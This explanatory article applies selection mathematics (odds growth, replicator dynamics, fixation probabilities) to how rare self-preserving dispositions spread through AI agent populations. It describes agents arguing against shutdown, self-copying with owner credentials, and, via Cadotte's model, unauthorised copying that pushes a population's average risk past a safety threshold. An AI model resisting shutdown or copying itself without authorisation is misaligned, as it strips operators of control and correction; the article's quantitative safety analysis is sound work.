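# The growth-rate arithmetic of rare self-preserving dispositions in AI populations

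## The argument and the quantities in it

An AI agent is a program in which a model, usually a large language model, works through a task over many steps and acts on its surroundings with tools such as a web browser or a command line. People run these agents in large numbers, and operators shut some down, leave others running and copy the ones they like. If some agents survive more often than the rest, or leave more copies, and the copies have the same tendency, then that kind of agent becomes more common. This happens even if no agent wants to survive.

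A *self-preserving disposition* is any tendency of an agent that makes it more likely to stay running or to leave copies, whether or not the agent reasons about survival. An agent that argues against its own shutdown has one, and so does an agent that is awkward for its owner to replace because many of the office's spreadsheets depend on it. Agents with the disposition are *carriers*. In the first half of the twentieth century, population geneticists solved, for genes, the problem of whether a few carriers in a large population become the majority, and how soon.

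### Lewontin's conditions and Hendrycks's use of them

The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals differ (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in what they contribute to later generations (inheritance). While all three hold, the population changes.

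Lewontin also pointed out that the principles don't specify a mechanism of inheritance or require scarcity. Traits can therefore be passed on culturally as well as genetically. And if two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still becomes a larger share of the population. Both omissions make the principles easier to apply to software.

The 1970 wording has a flaw, which Peter Godfrey-Smith describes in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). It requires fitness itself to be heritable, when a heritable trait is enough. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height then stops affecting how many offspring anyone has. Lewontin's later version requires the trait to be heritable instead. For AI agents, this means the disposition has to pass to the copies,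 but its usefulness may change as soon as operators change their habits.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applies the conditions to AI. He expects variation because different users want different things from their agents. He expects inheritance, which he calls retention, because developers copy old systems, modify them or let new systems learn from them, and because even models trained from scratch reuse architectures and datasets. He expects unequal reproduction because some AIs will be adopted more than others. In one example that directly concerns self-preservation, an AI that is simple to deactivate is much more likely to be removed than one so deeply embedded in daily operations that switching it off is a nuisance.

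From there, Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between militaries will make the most influential AIs selfish, meaning that they spread their own information at others' expense, with or without intent. This conclusion is contested, partly because people who choose AI systems may act more like breeders than like a wild environment. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) accepts the danger only for superintelligent AIs that reproduce without human supervision.

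An appendix to the 2023 paper states the conditions more strictly, following Godfrey-Smith. The trait must vary together with the amount of information that individuals leave behind, and it must be part of the cause of that variation. The causal condition matters because a capable model might be both popular and stubborn, in which case stubbornness would spread because of the model's capability, without contributing to the spread itself. The definition of a self-preserving disposition above includes the causal condition.

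Hendrycks regards the presence of natural selection as settled, but its intensity as an open, quantitative question. *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a reply posted within weeks on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, asked for an actual model, since evolutionary biology and economics have plenty. The model for a single trait spreading through a population is old and simple, but it is harder to decide what its terms refer to when the population consists of software.

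### Three kinds of member

At the coarsest level the members are *model weights*, the large files of numbers that training produces. Copying one means duplicating the file, exactly or with changes. A developer might download an open model and run it as it is, or fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller body of data) and publish the result. bturtel points out in *Darwin's LLMs* that a fine-tuned variant keeps most of its parent's traits unless the new training overwrites them. Some models are copied far more than others. On Hugging Face, a public repository for such files, the most popular models have millions of downloads and the least popular have none. Deletion can be incomplete, because a company can stop serving a model but can't recall a file that thousands of people have already saved. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on Hendrycks's argument, looks at whole product lines. It treats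 GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as successive generations and the market as the force that removes failures. On that reading the population is small and a generation takes a year or more.

An agent can also amount to a few text files, as in OpenClaw, an open-source framework that became popular in early 2026. The files hold the agent's personality and standing instructions, which distinguish it from other OpenClaw agents and total about 50 KB. The framework is free to download and relies on a separate language model for reasoning. To copy an agent, someone puts its files on another server and starts the framework there. The agent can do this itself if it has its owner's cloud credentials. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte. An agent with a megabyte of accumulated notes and history is a millionth of that size, and an ordinary home connection can upload it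 in about a second.

Deletion at this level means that somebody erases the files or the hosting company closes the server. If a model provider cuts the agent off, the files remain, and the agent can resume with another provider's model. Every copy therefore inherits a disposition written into the files, but a disposition that comes from the underlying model lasts only as long as the copies use that model or a similar one. An owner can also easily paste half of one agent's instructions into another's, which gives the resulting copy two parents.

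The smallest member is a *running instance*, which is one process with one task or conversation in its memory. Copying an instance means starting another process from the same weights and instructions. Deleting it means ending the process, which happens routinely to most instances when the task is over. Instances turn over fastest, but that doesn't by itself make them evolve rapidly. A thousand instances of the same model with the same instructions start out with nearly the same disposition, and if one does begin to stall its own shutdown, the next instance still starts from the original files. The difference is lost when the process ends unless something carries it over, such as a saved memory, an edited instruction file or a transcript that ends up in training data.

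Godfrey-Smith describes a biological case in which disease kills individuals of type B faster than those of type A, and none of them reproduce. Type A's share rises, but he is inclined to call this culling part of natural selection but not sufficient for it. The same applies to AI instances that can't pass anything on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes a distinction from the philosophy of biology between replicators, which pass on copies of themselves, and interactors, which interact with the environment as single units and whose success determines how much copying takes place. An AI instance is mostly an interactor, while the weights and text files behind it are replicators. Any calculation has to count at one level, because a trait can gain at one level and lose at another. Lewontin gives the example of the red mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*,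 in which abnormal particles crowd out normal ones inside a cell, but a mould with only abnormal particles dies. The AI counterpart would be a model whose instances resist shutdown and run longer, until the developer withdraws the model for that reason.

The disposition can also spread by imitation, which needs no file transfer. Hendrycks (2024), in lecture slides that share the title *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, lists imitation alongside copying and modification. Non-carriers that imitate a carrier become carriers themselves. Unlike ordinary copying, this slows down as non-carriers run out, so the simplest calculation omits it.

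### Share, odds, growth factor and advantage

If 10 of 100 agents are carriers, the carriers' *share*, p, is 0.10. Their *odds* are the number of carriers divided by the number of non-carriers, or p/(1 − p), which here is 10/90 ≈ 0.111. *Dominance* means a share above one half, which is the same as odds above 1.

A *turnover period* is one round in which operators keep, delete or copy members, after which the share is counted again. It may be an hour for running instances and many months for a company's models. The growth of both kinds of agent has to be measured over the same length of time, as another of Godfrey-Smith's cases shows. Every individual splits into two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. Individuals of both types have the same number of offspring, but A grows by a factor of 2 per day and B by a factor of √2, about 1.41, so A comes to make up almost all of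 the population.

The *growth factor*, w, is the expected number of members that one member accounts for after a period. It equals the member's chance of surviving plus its expected number of new copies. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues use the same sum for annual plants in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, where next year's seeds are the dormant seeds that survive plus the new seeds from plants that sprouted.

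Now let operators replace half of the 100 agents each period. An ordinary agent has a 50 percent chance of surviving and on average leaves half a copy, so

w = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

A carrier survives 55 percent of the time. If operators copy it as often as the others,

w = 0.55 + 0.5 = 1.05.

The *advantage*, s, is the fraction by which the carriers' growth factor exceeds the non-carriers'. With growth factors of 1.05 for carriers and 1 for non-carriers, s = 1.05/1 − 1 = 0.05.

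After one period the expected numbers are 10.5 carriers and 90 others. The odds have risen by exactly 5 percent, from 0.1111 to 0.1167, and the share has risen from 10 percent to 10.5/100.5, or 10.45 percent. The total is now 100.5. If there are only 100 places, 49.5 copies are made instead of 50, which lowers both growth factors by 0.005, to 1.045 and 0.995. Their ratio is still 1.05 to two decimals. The advantage is defined as a ratio because a change that affects both kinds equally then has almost no effect on it.

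The carrier's advantage depends heavily on the proviso about copying. If operators copy only the agents that survive, once each, the carrier's growth factor is 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 and its advantage doubles. But if the stubbornness that helps a carrier survive also annoys operators, so that they make 0.45 copies of the carrier per period instead of 0.5, then w is 1.00 and the advantage disappears.

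The rate of replacement matters too. The carrier in the example escapes one deletion in ten, since its risk falls from 50 percent to 45. If operators replaced only a tenth of the agents each period, the same knack would lower the risk from 10 percent to 9 and give an advantage of 0.01. In general, when the population is steady and the benefit lies in survival alone,

s = (fraction of deletions avoided) × (fraction of agents deleted per period).

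So survival alone cannot give an advantage larger than the fraction deleted, and any larger advantage has to come from extra copies. An agent that always survives gets s = 0.5 when half the population is deleted each period, and s = 0.1 when a tenth is deleted.

Counting per lifetime gives different figures. An ordinary agent in the example lasts two periods on average and leaves one copy. A carrier lasts 2.22 periods and leaves 1.11 copies, which is 11 percent more per lifetime but still 5 percent more per period. Smith and colleagues warn that neither kind of measure determines the other when generations overlap. Of the two, the rate per unit of time predicts the carriers' share at a given date.

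The advantage also depends on the agent's environment. Lewontin reports experiments on RNA molecules replicating in a test tube, where a mutant resisted a chemical that slows replication. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. Similarly, skill at arguing against shutdown gives an agent no advantage where a timer ends every process and nobody reads the arguments.

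### What the calculation needs

Five inputs go into the calculation:

- The starting share, p0. The example used 0.10 for convenience; a rare disposition might start at one in a million.
- The advantage, s, per turnover period.
- The fidelity of inheritance, which is 1 − u, where the loss rate u is the fraction of carriers' copies that lack the disposition. Imperfect inheritance can cancel selection completely. Godfrey-Smith reproduces a twelve-member example, due to the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which the fitter individuals leave more offspring and the trait is strongly heritable, yet the population stays the same because offspring tend to fall short of their parents.
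- The number of turnover periods, which is the time available divided by the length of a period. Hendrycks makes the same point about generations: their number matters, and years do not.
- The capacity, K, the largest number of agents that the available computing power can run at once. It limits growth, and in a small population it leaves more room for luck.

If inheritance is perfect, chance plays no part and there is no ceiling, the disposition's share depends only on its starting share, its advantage s and the number of periods. Its odds grow by a factor of 1 + s each period.

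## How a small advantage compounds

### The odds formula

Suppose a population has C carriers and N non-carriers. Over one turnover period each carrier accounts on average for w_C members and each non-carrier for w_N, and every copy of a carrier is itself a carrier. At the next count there are w_C × C carriers and w_N × N non-carriers. Dividing carriers by non-carriers gives the new odds:

new odds = (w_C / w_N) × (C / N) = (1 + s) × old odds.

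The total number of agents cancels out, so a rise in demand that doubles both growth factors doesn't change how fast the odds rise.

As long as s stays the same, the odds grow by the same factor every period, so

odds after t periods = (1 + s)^t × starting odds.

To find how long the carriers need to get from a share p0 to a share p1, solve this for t. Taking natural logarithms (ln) turns the repeated multiplication into a sum, and

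t = ln[ p1(1 − p0) / (p0(1 − p1)) ] / ln(1 + s).

The expression in square brackets is the final odds divided by the starting odds. If 10 of 100 agents are carriers, the starting odds are 1/9. The odds must grow ninefold, to 1, for carriers to make up half the population. At s = 0.05, that takes ln 9 / ln 1.05 = 2.197/0.0488, or about 45 periods.

The odds can keep growing at a fixed rate because they have no upper limit. The share's growth slows as carriers make up more of the population whose average they have to beat. Compounding a 10 percent share at 5 percent per period would give 50 percent after only 33 periods and more than 100 percent after 48, which is impossible.

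*A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection* (Haldane, 1924) derived this rule for organisms that reproduce asexually, and for species that live off the same resources but don't interbreed. Haldane measured selection by the shortfall of the weaker type. If 999 of them survive for every 1,000 of the stronger, the coefficient is 0.001. The stronger type's advantage, s, is then 0.001001, and the difference between the two measures matters only when selection is strong. With a coefficient of 0.001, Haldane calculated that the stronger type would take 9,184 generations to go from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent, while a modern calculator gives 9,186.

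For a trait that depends on one dominant or recessive gene in a population that mates at random, the same change takes 16,582 generations. Haldane found that sexual inheritance generally slows selection because mating keeps mixing the two types. Copying an AI agent file by file passes on everything, so the fast case applies to AI, at least where nobody combines two agents' instructions.

### The replicator equation

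The odds formula counts at fixed intervals. Where operators delete and copy agents at all hours, a continuous version is more natural, and Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, gave the one that is now standard. They considered a population in which each individual sticks to one strategy for life and its offspring use the same strategy. If the number of individuals with strategy i grows exponentially at the rate r_i, then differentiating that number divided by the total gives

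dp_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄).

The symbols are as follows.

- p_i is the share of the population that uses strategy i. (Taylor and Jonker write s_i, which would clash with s for the advantage.)
- dp_i/dt is the speed at which that share changes.
- r_i is the growth rate of type i, meaning the additional members that each member gives rise to per unit of time. It is negative if the type is shrinking.
- r̄ is the average growth rate of the whole population, with each type weighted by its share.

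A type therefore gains share whenever it grows faster than the average, even if every type is shrinking and it is just shrinking more slowly. Taylor and Jonker then let r_i be the payoff a strategy earns in a game against the rest of the population, so r_i can depend on what the others do. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) write in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that the name "replicator equation" came a few years later, and that the equation had already appeared in population genetics.

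With only carriers and non-carriers, the average growth rate is p r_C + (1 − p) r_N, where r_C and r_N are the two types' rates. Substituting this gives

dp/dt = (r_C − r_N) × p(1 − p).

If the difference r_C − r_N is a constant m, the odds grow by a factor of e^(mt) in time t. This is the same odds formula as before, with m = ln(1 + s) when time is measured in turnover periods. An advantage of 5 percent per period (s = 0.05) gives m ≈ 0.0488. For small advantages, s and m are nearly equal, and people often use them interchangeably.

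Taylor and Jonker also give a version for separate generations. In it, r is the net number of new individuals per individual in one step, so an individual that dies without offspring has r = −1, and r + 1 is the growth factor from the previous section. A type's new share is its old share times its growth factor, divided by the population's average growth factor. For the earlier example of 10 carriers among 100 agents, this gives the same 10.45 percent after one period.

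The speed of selection depends on the ratio of two types' growth factors, or equivalently on the difference between their growth rates. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* (Chevin, 2010) criticises biologists who divide the rates instead. Suppose non-carriers grow at a continuous rate of 10 percent a day and carriers at 11 percent in one population of agents, while in another the rates are 1 percent and 1.1 percent. The carriers' rate is a tenth higher in both populations. But the differences are 0.01 and 0.001 per day, so the carriers' odds double every 69 days in the first population and every 693 days in the second. Chevin looked at nine articles that measured fitness in continuous time and found that six reported only the ratio of the rates, which is not enough to calculate the speed of selection. A report that one kind of AI agent "grows 10 percent faster" than another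 omits the same information.

### Waiting times

The table gives the number of periods that carriers need to reach one half of the population, rounded to the nearest whole period.

| Advantage per period (s) | Periods for the odds to double | From one in a thousand | From one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.7 | 694 | 1,388 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 142 | 283 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 72 | 145 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 17 | 34 |
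| 100% | 1 | 10 | 20 |

The doubling times make the table easy to reproduce. Ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024, just enough to raise a carrier share of one in a thousand to one half. A share of one in a million needs twenty doublings to reach the same level.

That is also why a starting share a thousand times smaller only doubles the wait. It exactly doubles only because the larger share in the table is one in a thousand and the smaller is one in a million. In general, each further factor of a thousand adds another ten doublings. At an advantage of 1 percent, carriers that start at one in a billion need 2,083 periods, 1.5 times as many as from one in a million. A tenfold error in the starting share changes the wait by 231 periods at s = 0.01 and by 24 at s = 0.10. The calculation therefore tolerates a very poor estimate of how rare a disposition is, which helps when nobody has counted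 its carriers.

The time carriers take to reach half the population depends strongly on s, their growth advantage per period. When s is small, ln(1 + s) is close to s, so the wait is roughly inversely proportional to s. For carriers that start at one in a thousand, halving the advantage from 2 percent to 1 percent lengthens the wait from 349 to 694 periods. The effect is weaker for large advantages, and halving the advantage from 100 percent to 50 percent lengthens the same wait from 10 periods to 17. An estimate of s must also have the right sign, because the odds of carriers to non-carriers stay constant at s = 0 and halve every 69 periods at s = −0.01.

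The 5 percent and 1 percent rows fit the earlier example of a carrier that escapes one deletion in ten, in populations where operators delete half or a tenth of the agents each period. Such carriers take 142 periods to grow from one in a thousand to one half of the first population, and 694 periods in the second. In the second population, even agents that are never deleted need at least 72 periods to grow that much through survival alone. An advantage of 100 percent requires extra copies, unless operators delete all other agents every period.

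The formula also works in reverse, to find the advantage that carriers would need in order to take over within a given number of periods:

s = (final odds / starting odds)^(1/t) − 1.

Carriers that start at one in a thousand need an advantage of 41 percent per period to reach half the population in 20 periods, 7 percent to reach it in 100, and 0.7 percent to reach it in 1,000. If they start at one in a million, they need 100 percent, 15 percent and 1.4 percent.

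Haldane calculated the advantage of dark peppered moths over pale ones from how quickly the dark form spread. It appeared in Manchester in 1848 and had replaced the pale form there some time before 1901. Haldane assumed that at most 1 percent of the moths were dark in 1848 and at least 99 percent in 1898, with one generation a year. To spread that fast, at least three dark moths had to survive for every two pale ones, an advantage of 50 percent. This figure accounts for sexual inheritance. If moths copied themselves, an advantage of about 20 percent would have been enough.

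### The long flat start

A type that is on its way to taking over a population makes up a negligible share of it for most of that time. The next table shows carriers that start at one in a million with a 5 percent advantage.

| Period | Carriers per million agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 11 |
| 100 | 131 |
| 150 | 1,506 |
| 200 | 17,000 |
| 250 | 165,000 |
| 300 | 695,000 |
| 350 | 963,000 |

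Carriers take 189 periods to reach 1 percent of the population, then only 94 more to reach half, at period 283. During the first 189 periods, an operator who inspected 100 randomly chosen agents at every count would expect to find an average of less than one carrier per inspection.

Nothing speeds up at period 189. The odds rise by 5 percent in every period from beginning to end. The share is what changes at an uneven pace, and its change in one period is

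s × p(1 − p) / (1 + s p).

The product p(1 − p) is tiny when carriers are rare, because there are few of them to leave copies, and when they are almost everywhere, because there are few non-carriers left to displace. An advantage of 5 percent adds 0.05 percentage points per period at a share of 1 percent, 1.2 points at one half, and 0.05 again at 99 percent. Plotted against time, the share follows an S-shaped *logistic curve*, which Haldane drew in 1924 and described as symmetrical about its middle. So the carriers in the example take 94 periods to get from 1 percent to one half and another 94 to reach 99 percent.

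By a rule of thumb in Barton's (2016) lecture notes on population genetics, a rare type takes about ln(1/p0)/s generations to become noticeable, then spends on the order of 1/s generations at intermediate shares. Only the length of the rare phase depends on the type's starting share. In Barton's example, the starting share p0 is one in 100,000 and the advantage s is 1 percent. The rare phase lasts about 1,150 generations, and the move from 10 percent to 90 percent takes about 440.

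Barton also plots the odds on a logarithmic scale, where the S-curve becomes a straight line with a slope equal to the advantage (measured as a logarithm, like m above). An observer can use this to notice the process early. Suppose carriers make up 0.1 percent of a population, and 20 periods later they make up 0.2 percent. The odds have doubled in 20 periods, so the advantage is about 3.5 percent, and if it lasts the carriers will reach one half in another 179 periods. It is difficult to count carriers accurately enough for this. At a share of 0.1 percent, an observer has to examine 100,000 agents to find 100 carriers, and the count from a random sample of that size will be off by ten or so either way through chance.

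### Cadotte's crossing time

*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026), a November preprint by an independent researcher, applies the odds formula to AI agents that copy themselves. Its numbers are illustrative, not measured on real agents, but the arithmetic is correct and simple enough to check by hand.

In Cadotte's example, 10 percent of a population belongs to a variant with twice the growth factor of the rest. After one generation the variant's share is

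0.1 × 2 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) = 2/11,

or 18.2 percent. The share has not quite doubled, though the odds have, from 1/9 to 2/9. After another generation they are 4/9 and the share is 30.8 percent.

Cadotte then gives each variant a fixed risk, which is the probability that an agent produces an unauthorised copy when it has an opportunity. The risk is 0.01 for the ordinary variant and 0.51 for the fast-growing one. The population's average risk is

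0.01 + 0.50 × (share of the fast-growing variant),

so it begins at 0.06. It rises to 0.1009 after one generation and to 0.1638 after two. No agent has become any more dangerous in the meantime. A test of one agent of each variant would give the same two results at the end as at the start, and only a new count of how many agents belong to each variant would reveal the difference.

Now suppose that somebody certified this population as safe on the condition that its average risk stayed at or below 0.11. The average hits that limit when the fast-growing variant's share reaches 20 percent, because 0.01 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.11. The time until then comes from the odds formula with p0 = 0.10 and p1 = 0.20:

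t = ln(9/4) / ln 2 = 1.17 generations.

Since the count takes place once per generation, the population first breaks the limit at generation 2. (Readers who go to the preprint should know that Cadotte writes s for the logarithm of the ratio of growth factors. A doubling is s = 0.69 there, and s = 1 in the notation used above.)

The average risk may pass the limit sooner if agents that copy themselves more also have more opportunities to go wrong. If each agent's number of opportunities is proportional to its growth factor, the average risk per opportunity in one generation equals the average risk per agent in the next. The average risk per opportunity is therefore 0.1009 at generation 0 and passes the limit at generation 1.

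Cadotte also calculates the expected total of unauthorised copies over eight generations with ten opportunities in each. The total is 4.8 if the two variants grow equally fast and 22.3 if the risky variant has twice the growth factor. Both cases have 80 opportunities, and the unauthorised copies don't join the population or affect its growth, so the whole difference comes from the risky variant's rising share of the population.

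A twofold advantage is very large, so the average crosses the limit abruptly. With a 5 percent advantage and the same starting share, the average would take 16.6 periods to reach the limit. If the risky variant started at one in a thousand, the average would take 113 periods, still well before the variant reached half the population at 142 periods. The worse the variant behaves compared with the rest, the earlier the average passes the limit, and a far worse variant can push it past while still a small minority. One half is therefore a convenient marker for the arithmetic but has no special significance for safety.

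### When the formula holds

The replicator equation is accurate only for large populations. Hofbauer and Sigmund state the condition as an infinite population, or else shares that represent averages over many populations. In small populations, even the average departs from the equation. Cadotte works out the most extreme case, a population of two that starts with one agent of each variant, where one variant has a twofold advantage. Each new agent draws its parent at random, with the fitter variant twice as likely to be chosen. The equation gives the fitter variant a share of 80 percent after two generations, but the true average is 20/27, or 74 percent, because in some runs the fitter variant has already died out. Even among a million agents, a new disposition with a single carrier can easily vanish by chance before its advantage has had time to increase its share.

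This calculation also requires the advantage to stay constant. If it varies from one period to the next, multiplying the odds by each period's factor in turn still gives the right result, but using the average advantage does not. Suppose operators alternately favour and penalise a disposition, so that its advantage is +10 percent in one period and −10 percent in the next. The average advantage is zero, but the odds change by a factor of 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 every two periods and fall by about 40 percent over 100 periods.

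The calculation is different if the advantage depends on the carriers' share of the population, for example because operators start looking for carriers once they are common, or on how crowded the population is. In Chevin's example, two types grow at different rates when there is plenty of room but have the same maximum population size, so the advantage shrinks towards zero as the room runs out.

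The advantage can also change when the non-carriers improve. The formula treats them as a single kind with one growth factor, but developers keep releasing new models. If a new model without the disposition has a growth factor of 1.10, the ratio of carriers at 1.05 to that model falls by about 4.5 percent per period, however well the carriers do against the old models. Such a competitor would very likely appear within the 1,388 periods of the table's slowest case.

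Finally, the derivation requires perfect inheritance, meaning that every copy of a carrier is also a carrier. Retraining or editing may remove the disposition from some copies, and if that happens often enough, the odds stop rising.

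## Why most rare traits are lost by chance

In a population of a million agents, a trait with a share of one in a million has a single carrier. With a 5 percent advantage, the odds formula gives an average of 1.05 carriers after one period. The actual number depends on whether the operator keeps or deletes that one agent and whether anyone copies it.

The carrier in the earlier example survives a period 55 percent of the time and leaves half a copy on average. If copies arise independently and at random, following a Poisson distribution, the chance that it leaves none is e^(−0.5), or 61 percent. The chance that operators delete the carrier and it leaves no copies is therefore 0.45 × 0.61, or 27 percent. In that case the disposition is lost despite its advantage.

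The geneticist Ronald Fisher found in 1922 that an advantage hardly helps while a trait is rare. *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* (Charlesworth 2022) explains that he drew each individual's number of offspring from a Poisson distribution and replaced the whole population every generation. A mutant with a 10 percent advantage leaves no offspring 33 percent of the time, against 37 percent for a mutant with no advantage. Fisher also calculated that a mutant with no advantage has a 2 percent chance of still having descendants after 100 generations, and that the surviving lines then have 50 members on average. Since 2 percent of 50 is 1, the average across all lines is still one member, as at the start, although 98 percent of the lines have died out.

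### Haldane's approximation

Haldane worked out the chance that a lineage lasts for good in 1927, in the fifth part of the series that began with the 1924 paper. Let x be the probability that a single carrier's lineage eventually dies out. If the carrier accounts for k members at the next count, each of them starts a lineage of its own, and all k must die out, which has probability x^k. Averaging over a Poisson-distributed k with mean 1 + s gives

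x = e^((1 + s)(x − 1)).

Now write q for 1 − x, the chance that the lineage lasts:

1 − q = e^(−(1 + s)q).

When y is small, e^(−y) is close to 1 − y + y²/2. Using this, and dropping the tiny terms in which s multiplies q², leaves

1 − q ≈ 1 − (1 + s)q + q²/2,

which simplifies to sq ≈ q²/2, or **q ≈ 2s**.

A carrier with a 1 percent advantage therefore founds a lasting lineage about 2 percent of the time. The approximation is too high for large advantages. For a 10 percent advantage it gives 20 percent, while the exact equation gives 17.6 percent. A carrier with twice the usual growth factor succeeds 80 percent of the time. Charlesworth remarks that students are often surprised that a mutation with a 10 percent advantage usually disappears.

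The derivation needs several assumptions:

- Carriers are so rare that they don't compete with each other.
- The total population is steady, so that an ordinary member accounts for one member per period on average.
- Every carrier's fate is independent of the others'.
- The advantage is small and constant, and every copy inherits the disposition.
- The number of members that one member accounts for has a Poisson distribution, whose variance is about 1 here.

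*Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the last assumption and gives the general rule as 2s/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in the number of copies per agent. Uneven copying raises the variance and lowers the chance of success. Suppose operators replace all agents every period by making ten copies of each agent in a randomly chosen tenth of the population and none of the rest. The variance is then 9, and a carrier with a 1 percent advantage succeeds about 0.2 percent of the time.

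Long-lived agents have the opposite effect, because what happens to an agent that usually survives is fairly predictable from one period to the next. If half the agents are deleted each period, as in the earlier example, the variance is about 0.75, and a carrier with a 5 percent advantage has a 13 percent chance of establishing its disposition. If only a tenth are deleted, the advantage falls to 1 percent, but the variance also falls, to 0.18, so the chance is still about 11 percent. Slow replacement therefore hardly raises the risk that a disposition vanishes. The 2 percent figure applies to populations in which every agent is replaced each period.

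Population growth also makes a rare trait less likely to be lost by chance. If the number of agents rises by 5 percent per period, a carrier with a 1 percent advantage has a growth factor of 1.01 × 1.05, or about 1.06, and its lineage has an 11 percent chance of lasting. An ordinary agent's lineage has a 9 percent chance, so most of the carrier's chance comes from population growth. Otto and Whitlock (1997), in *The Probability of Fixation in Populations of Changing Size*, calculate the chances for several patterns of growth and decline.

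### How many attempts, and how many carriers

If one attempt succeeds 2 percent of the time, n independent attempts all fail with probability 0.98^n. For a 90 percent chance of at least one success,

n = ln 0.1 / ln 0.98 ≈ 114.

A disposition with a 1 percent advantage would thus have to arise about 114 separate times for a 90 percent chance that at least one lineage avoids being lost by chance, and 35 times for an even chance. With the uneven copying described above, a 90 percent chance would require it to arise over 1,000 times.

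The same arithmetic applies to several carriers at once if their fates are independent. With k carriers in a large population, the chance that all their lineages die out is about e^(−2ks). At a 1 percent advantage, that chance is 82 percent for 10 carriers, 14 percent for 100, and 0.25 percent for 300. Loss by chance is generally unlikely once the number of carriers is a few times 1/s. In their proof, Boenkost and colleagues first find the chance that the carriers reach a number somewhat above 1/s, then show that carriers that get that far almost always take over.

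The number of carriers therefore matters as well as their share. One in a million means one carrier among a million agents but a thousand among a billion. At s = 0.05, the trait is practically certain to last if it starts with a thousand carriers, and the odds formula's 283 periods to reach one half is a good forecast. A single carrier's lineage dies out about 91 percent of the time. If it lasts, it tends to be well ahead of the formula, because the formula's average includes the lineages that die out. Lasting lineages are eventually about eleven times as large as that average, so they typically reach one half about 40 periods early.

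### Kimura's formula and the Moran process

Strictly, Haldane's result is the chance that a lineage never dies out in an infinite population, as the blog post *couple of notes on fixation prob. of beneficial allele* (2013) points out. In a finite population without new mutations, one type must eventually take over completely, which geneticists call *fixation*. *The fixation probability of beneficial mutations* (Patwa and Wahl, 2008) defines the *fixation probability* as the probability that a type's share eventually reaches 1.

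Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, gave a formula that covers any starting share. Kimura treated the share as a quantity that moves continuously, with a steady push from selection and random jolts from sampling. The version for asexual organisms fits AI agents. Let N now stand for the total number of members, carriers and non-carriers together, and suppose their numbers of offspring have a variance of about 1. Then carriers that start at share p take over with probability

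u(p) = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

For a single carrier p is 1/N, so the numerator is 1 − e^(−2s), which is close to 2s. In a large population the denominator is close to 1, and Haldane's result reappears. As s approaches zero, u(p) approaches p, so a single carrier with no advantage takes over with probability 1/N. (Kimura's own equations have 4Ns in the exponent, because each of N diploid individuals has two copies of every gene.)

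Kimura's formula is an approximation, but the Moran process, which Patrick Moran introduced in 1958, has an exact solution. At each step, a random member of the population copies itself, and the copy replaces a random member. This is similar to an operator replacing agents one at a time instead of in rounds. In *The survival of a mutant gene under selection*, Moran applied a model with overlapping generations to a single mutant and compared the results with Fisher's.

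Suppose a carrier is r = 1 + s times as likely as a non-carrier to be the one that makes the copy. The number of carriers rises when a carrier replaces a non-carrier and falls when a non-carrier replaces a carrier. Whatever the current number, a rise is exactly r times as likely as a fall. The process is then the same as a gambler who makes even-money bets with slightly favourable odds until either broke or in possession of all the money. The chance that a single carrier takes over is

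(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

In a large population, a trait with a 1 percent advantage has about a 1 percent chance of taking over under the Moran process, half of Haldane's figure. The chance is lower because some members die right away and others live long enough to leave many copies. This makes the variance in copies per lifetime, ρ², about 2, so 2s/ρ² is about s.

Estimates of whether a disposition takes over are safer than estimates of how long that takes, because the time can depend more on the choice of model. Molina and Earn (2017), in *On selection in finite populations*, warn that models with the same mean and variance for each change in the share can still differ wildly in how long one type takes to win.

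### When chance outweighs selection

*Drift* is change in the share due to chance alone. The table applies Kimura's formula to a single carrier that has a 1 percent advantage, one that has no advantage, and one that operators slightly penalise.

| Members (N) | Takeover with no advantage | With a 1% advantage | With a 1% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.3% | 9.3% | 7.4% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
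| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.0% | about 4 in 100 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 2.0% | practically never |

In a population of a thousand, a rare disposition with a 1 percent advantage is 20 times as likely to take over as one with no advantage. In a population of twelve, the same advantage barely changes the odds, and a disposition that operators dislike is almost as likely to take over as one they favour. The dividing line is roughly s = 1/N, where s is the advantage and N is the population size. When s is far below 1/N, chance decides the outcome. *Moran Process*, a textbook chapter, states that a rare strategy may take hold by chance even with no advantage.

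Drift also works faster in small populations, where a trait usually takes over or disappears by chance long before selection has had time to act. In a population of twelve that all turn over each period, a trait that starts with a single carrier and takes over by luck does so in about 24 periods on average. By the odds formula, selection at s = 0.01 takes 241 periods to raise the carriers' share from one in twelve to one half.

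Biologists once disagreed about how much chance loss matters. The Dutch biologists Arend and Anna Hagedoorn argued that random sampling reduces variety in a species more than selection does. Fisher harshly reviewed their book and calculated that drift was negligibly slow because most species have millions of members. Charlesworth recounts that Sewall Wright then found the true rate was twice Fisher's. That rate was still tiny, so Fisher's point about large populations held, but the population size that matters is the number of members that reproduce independently.

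### The expected share in a finite population

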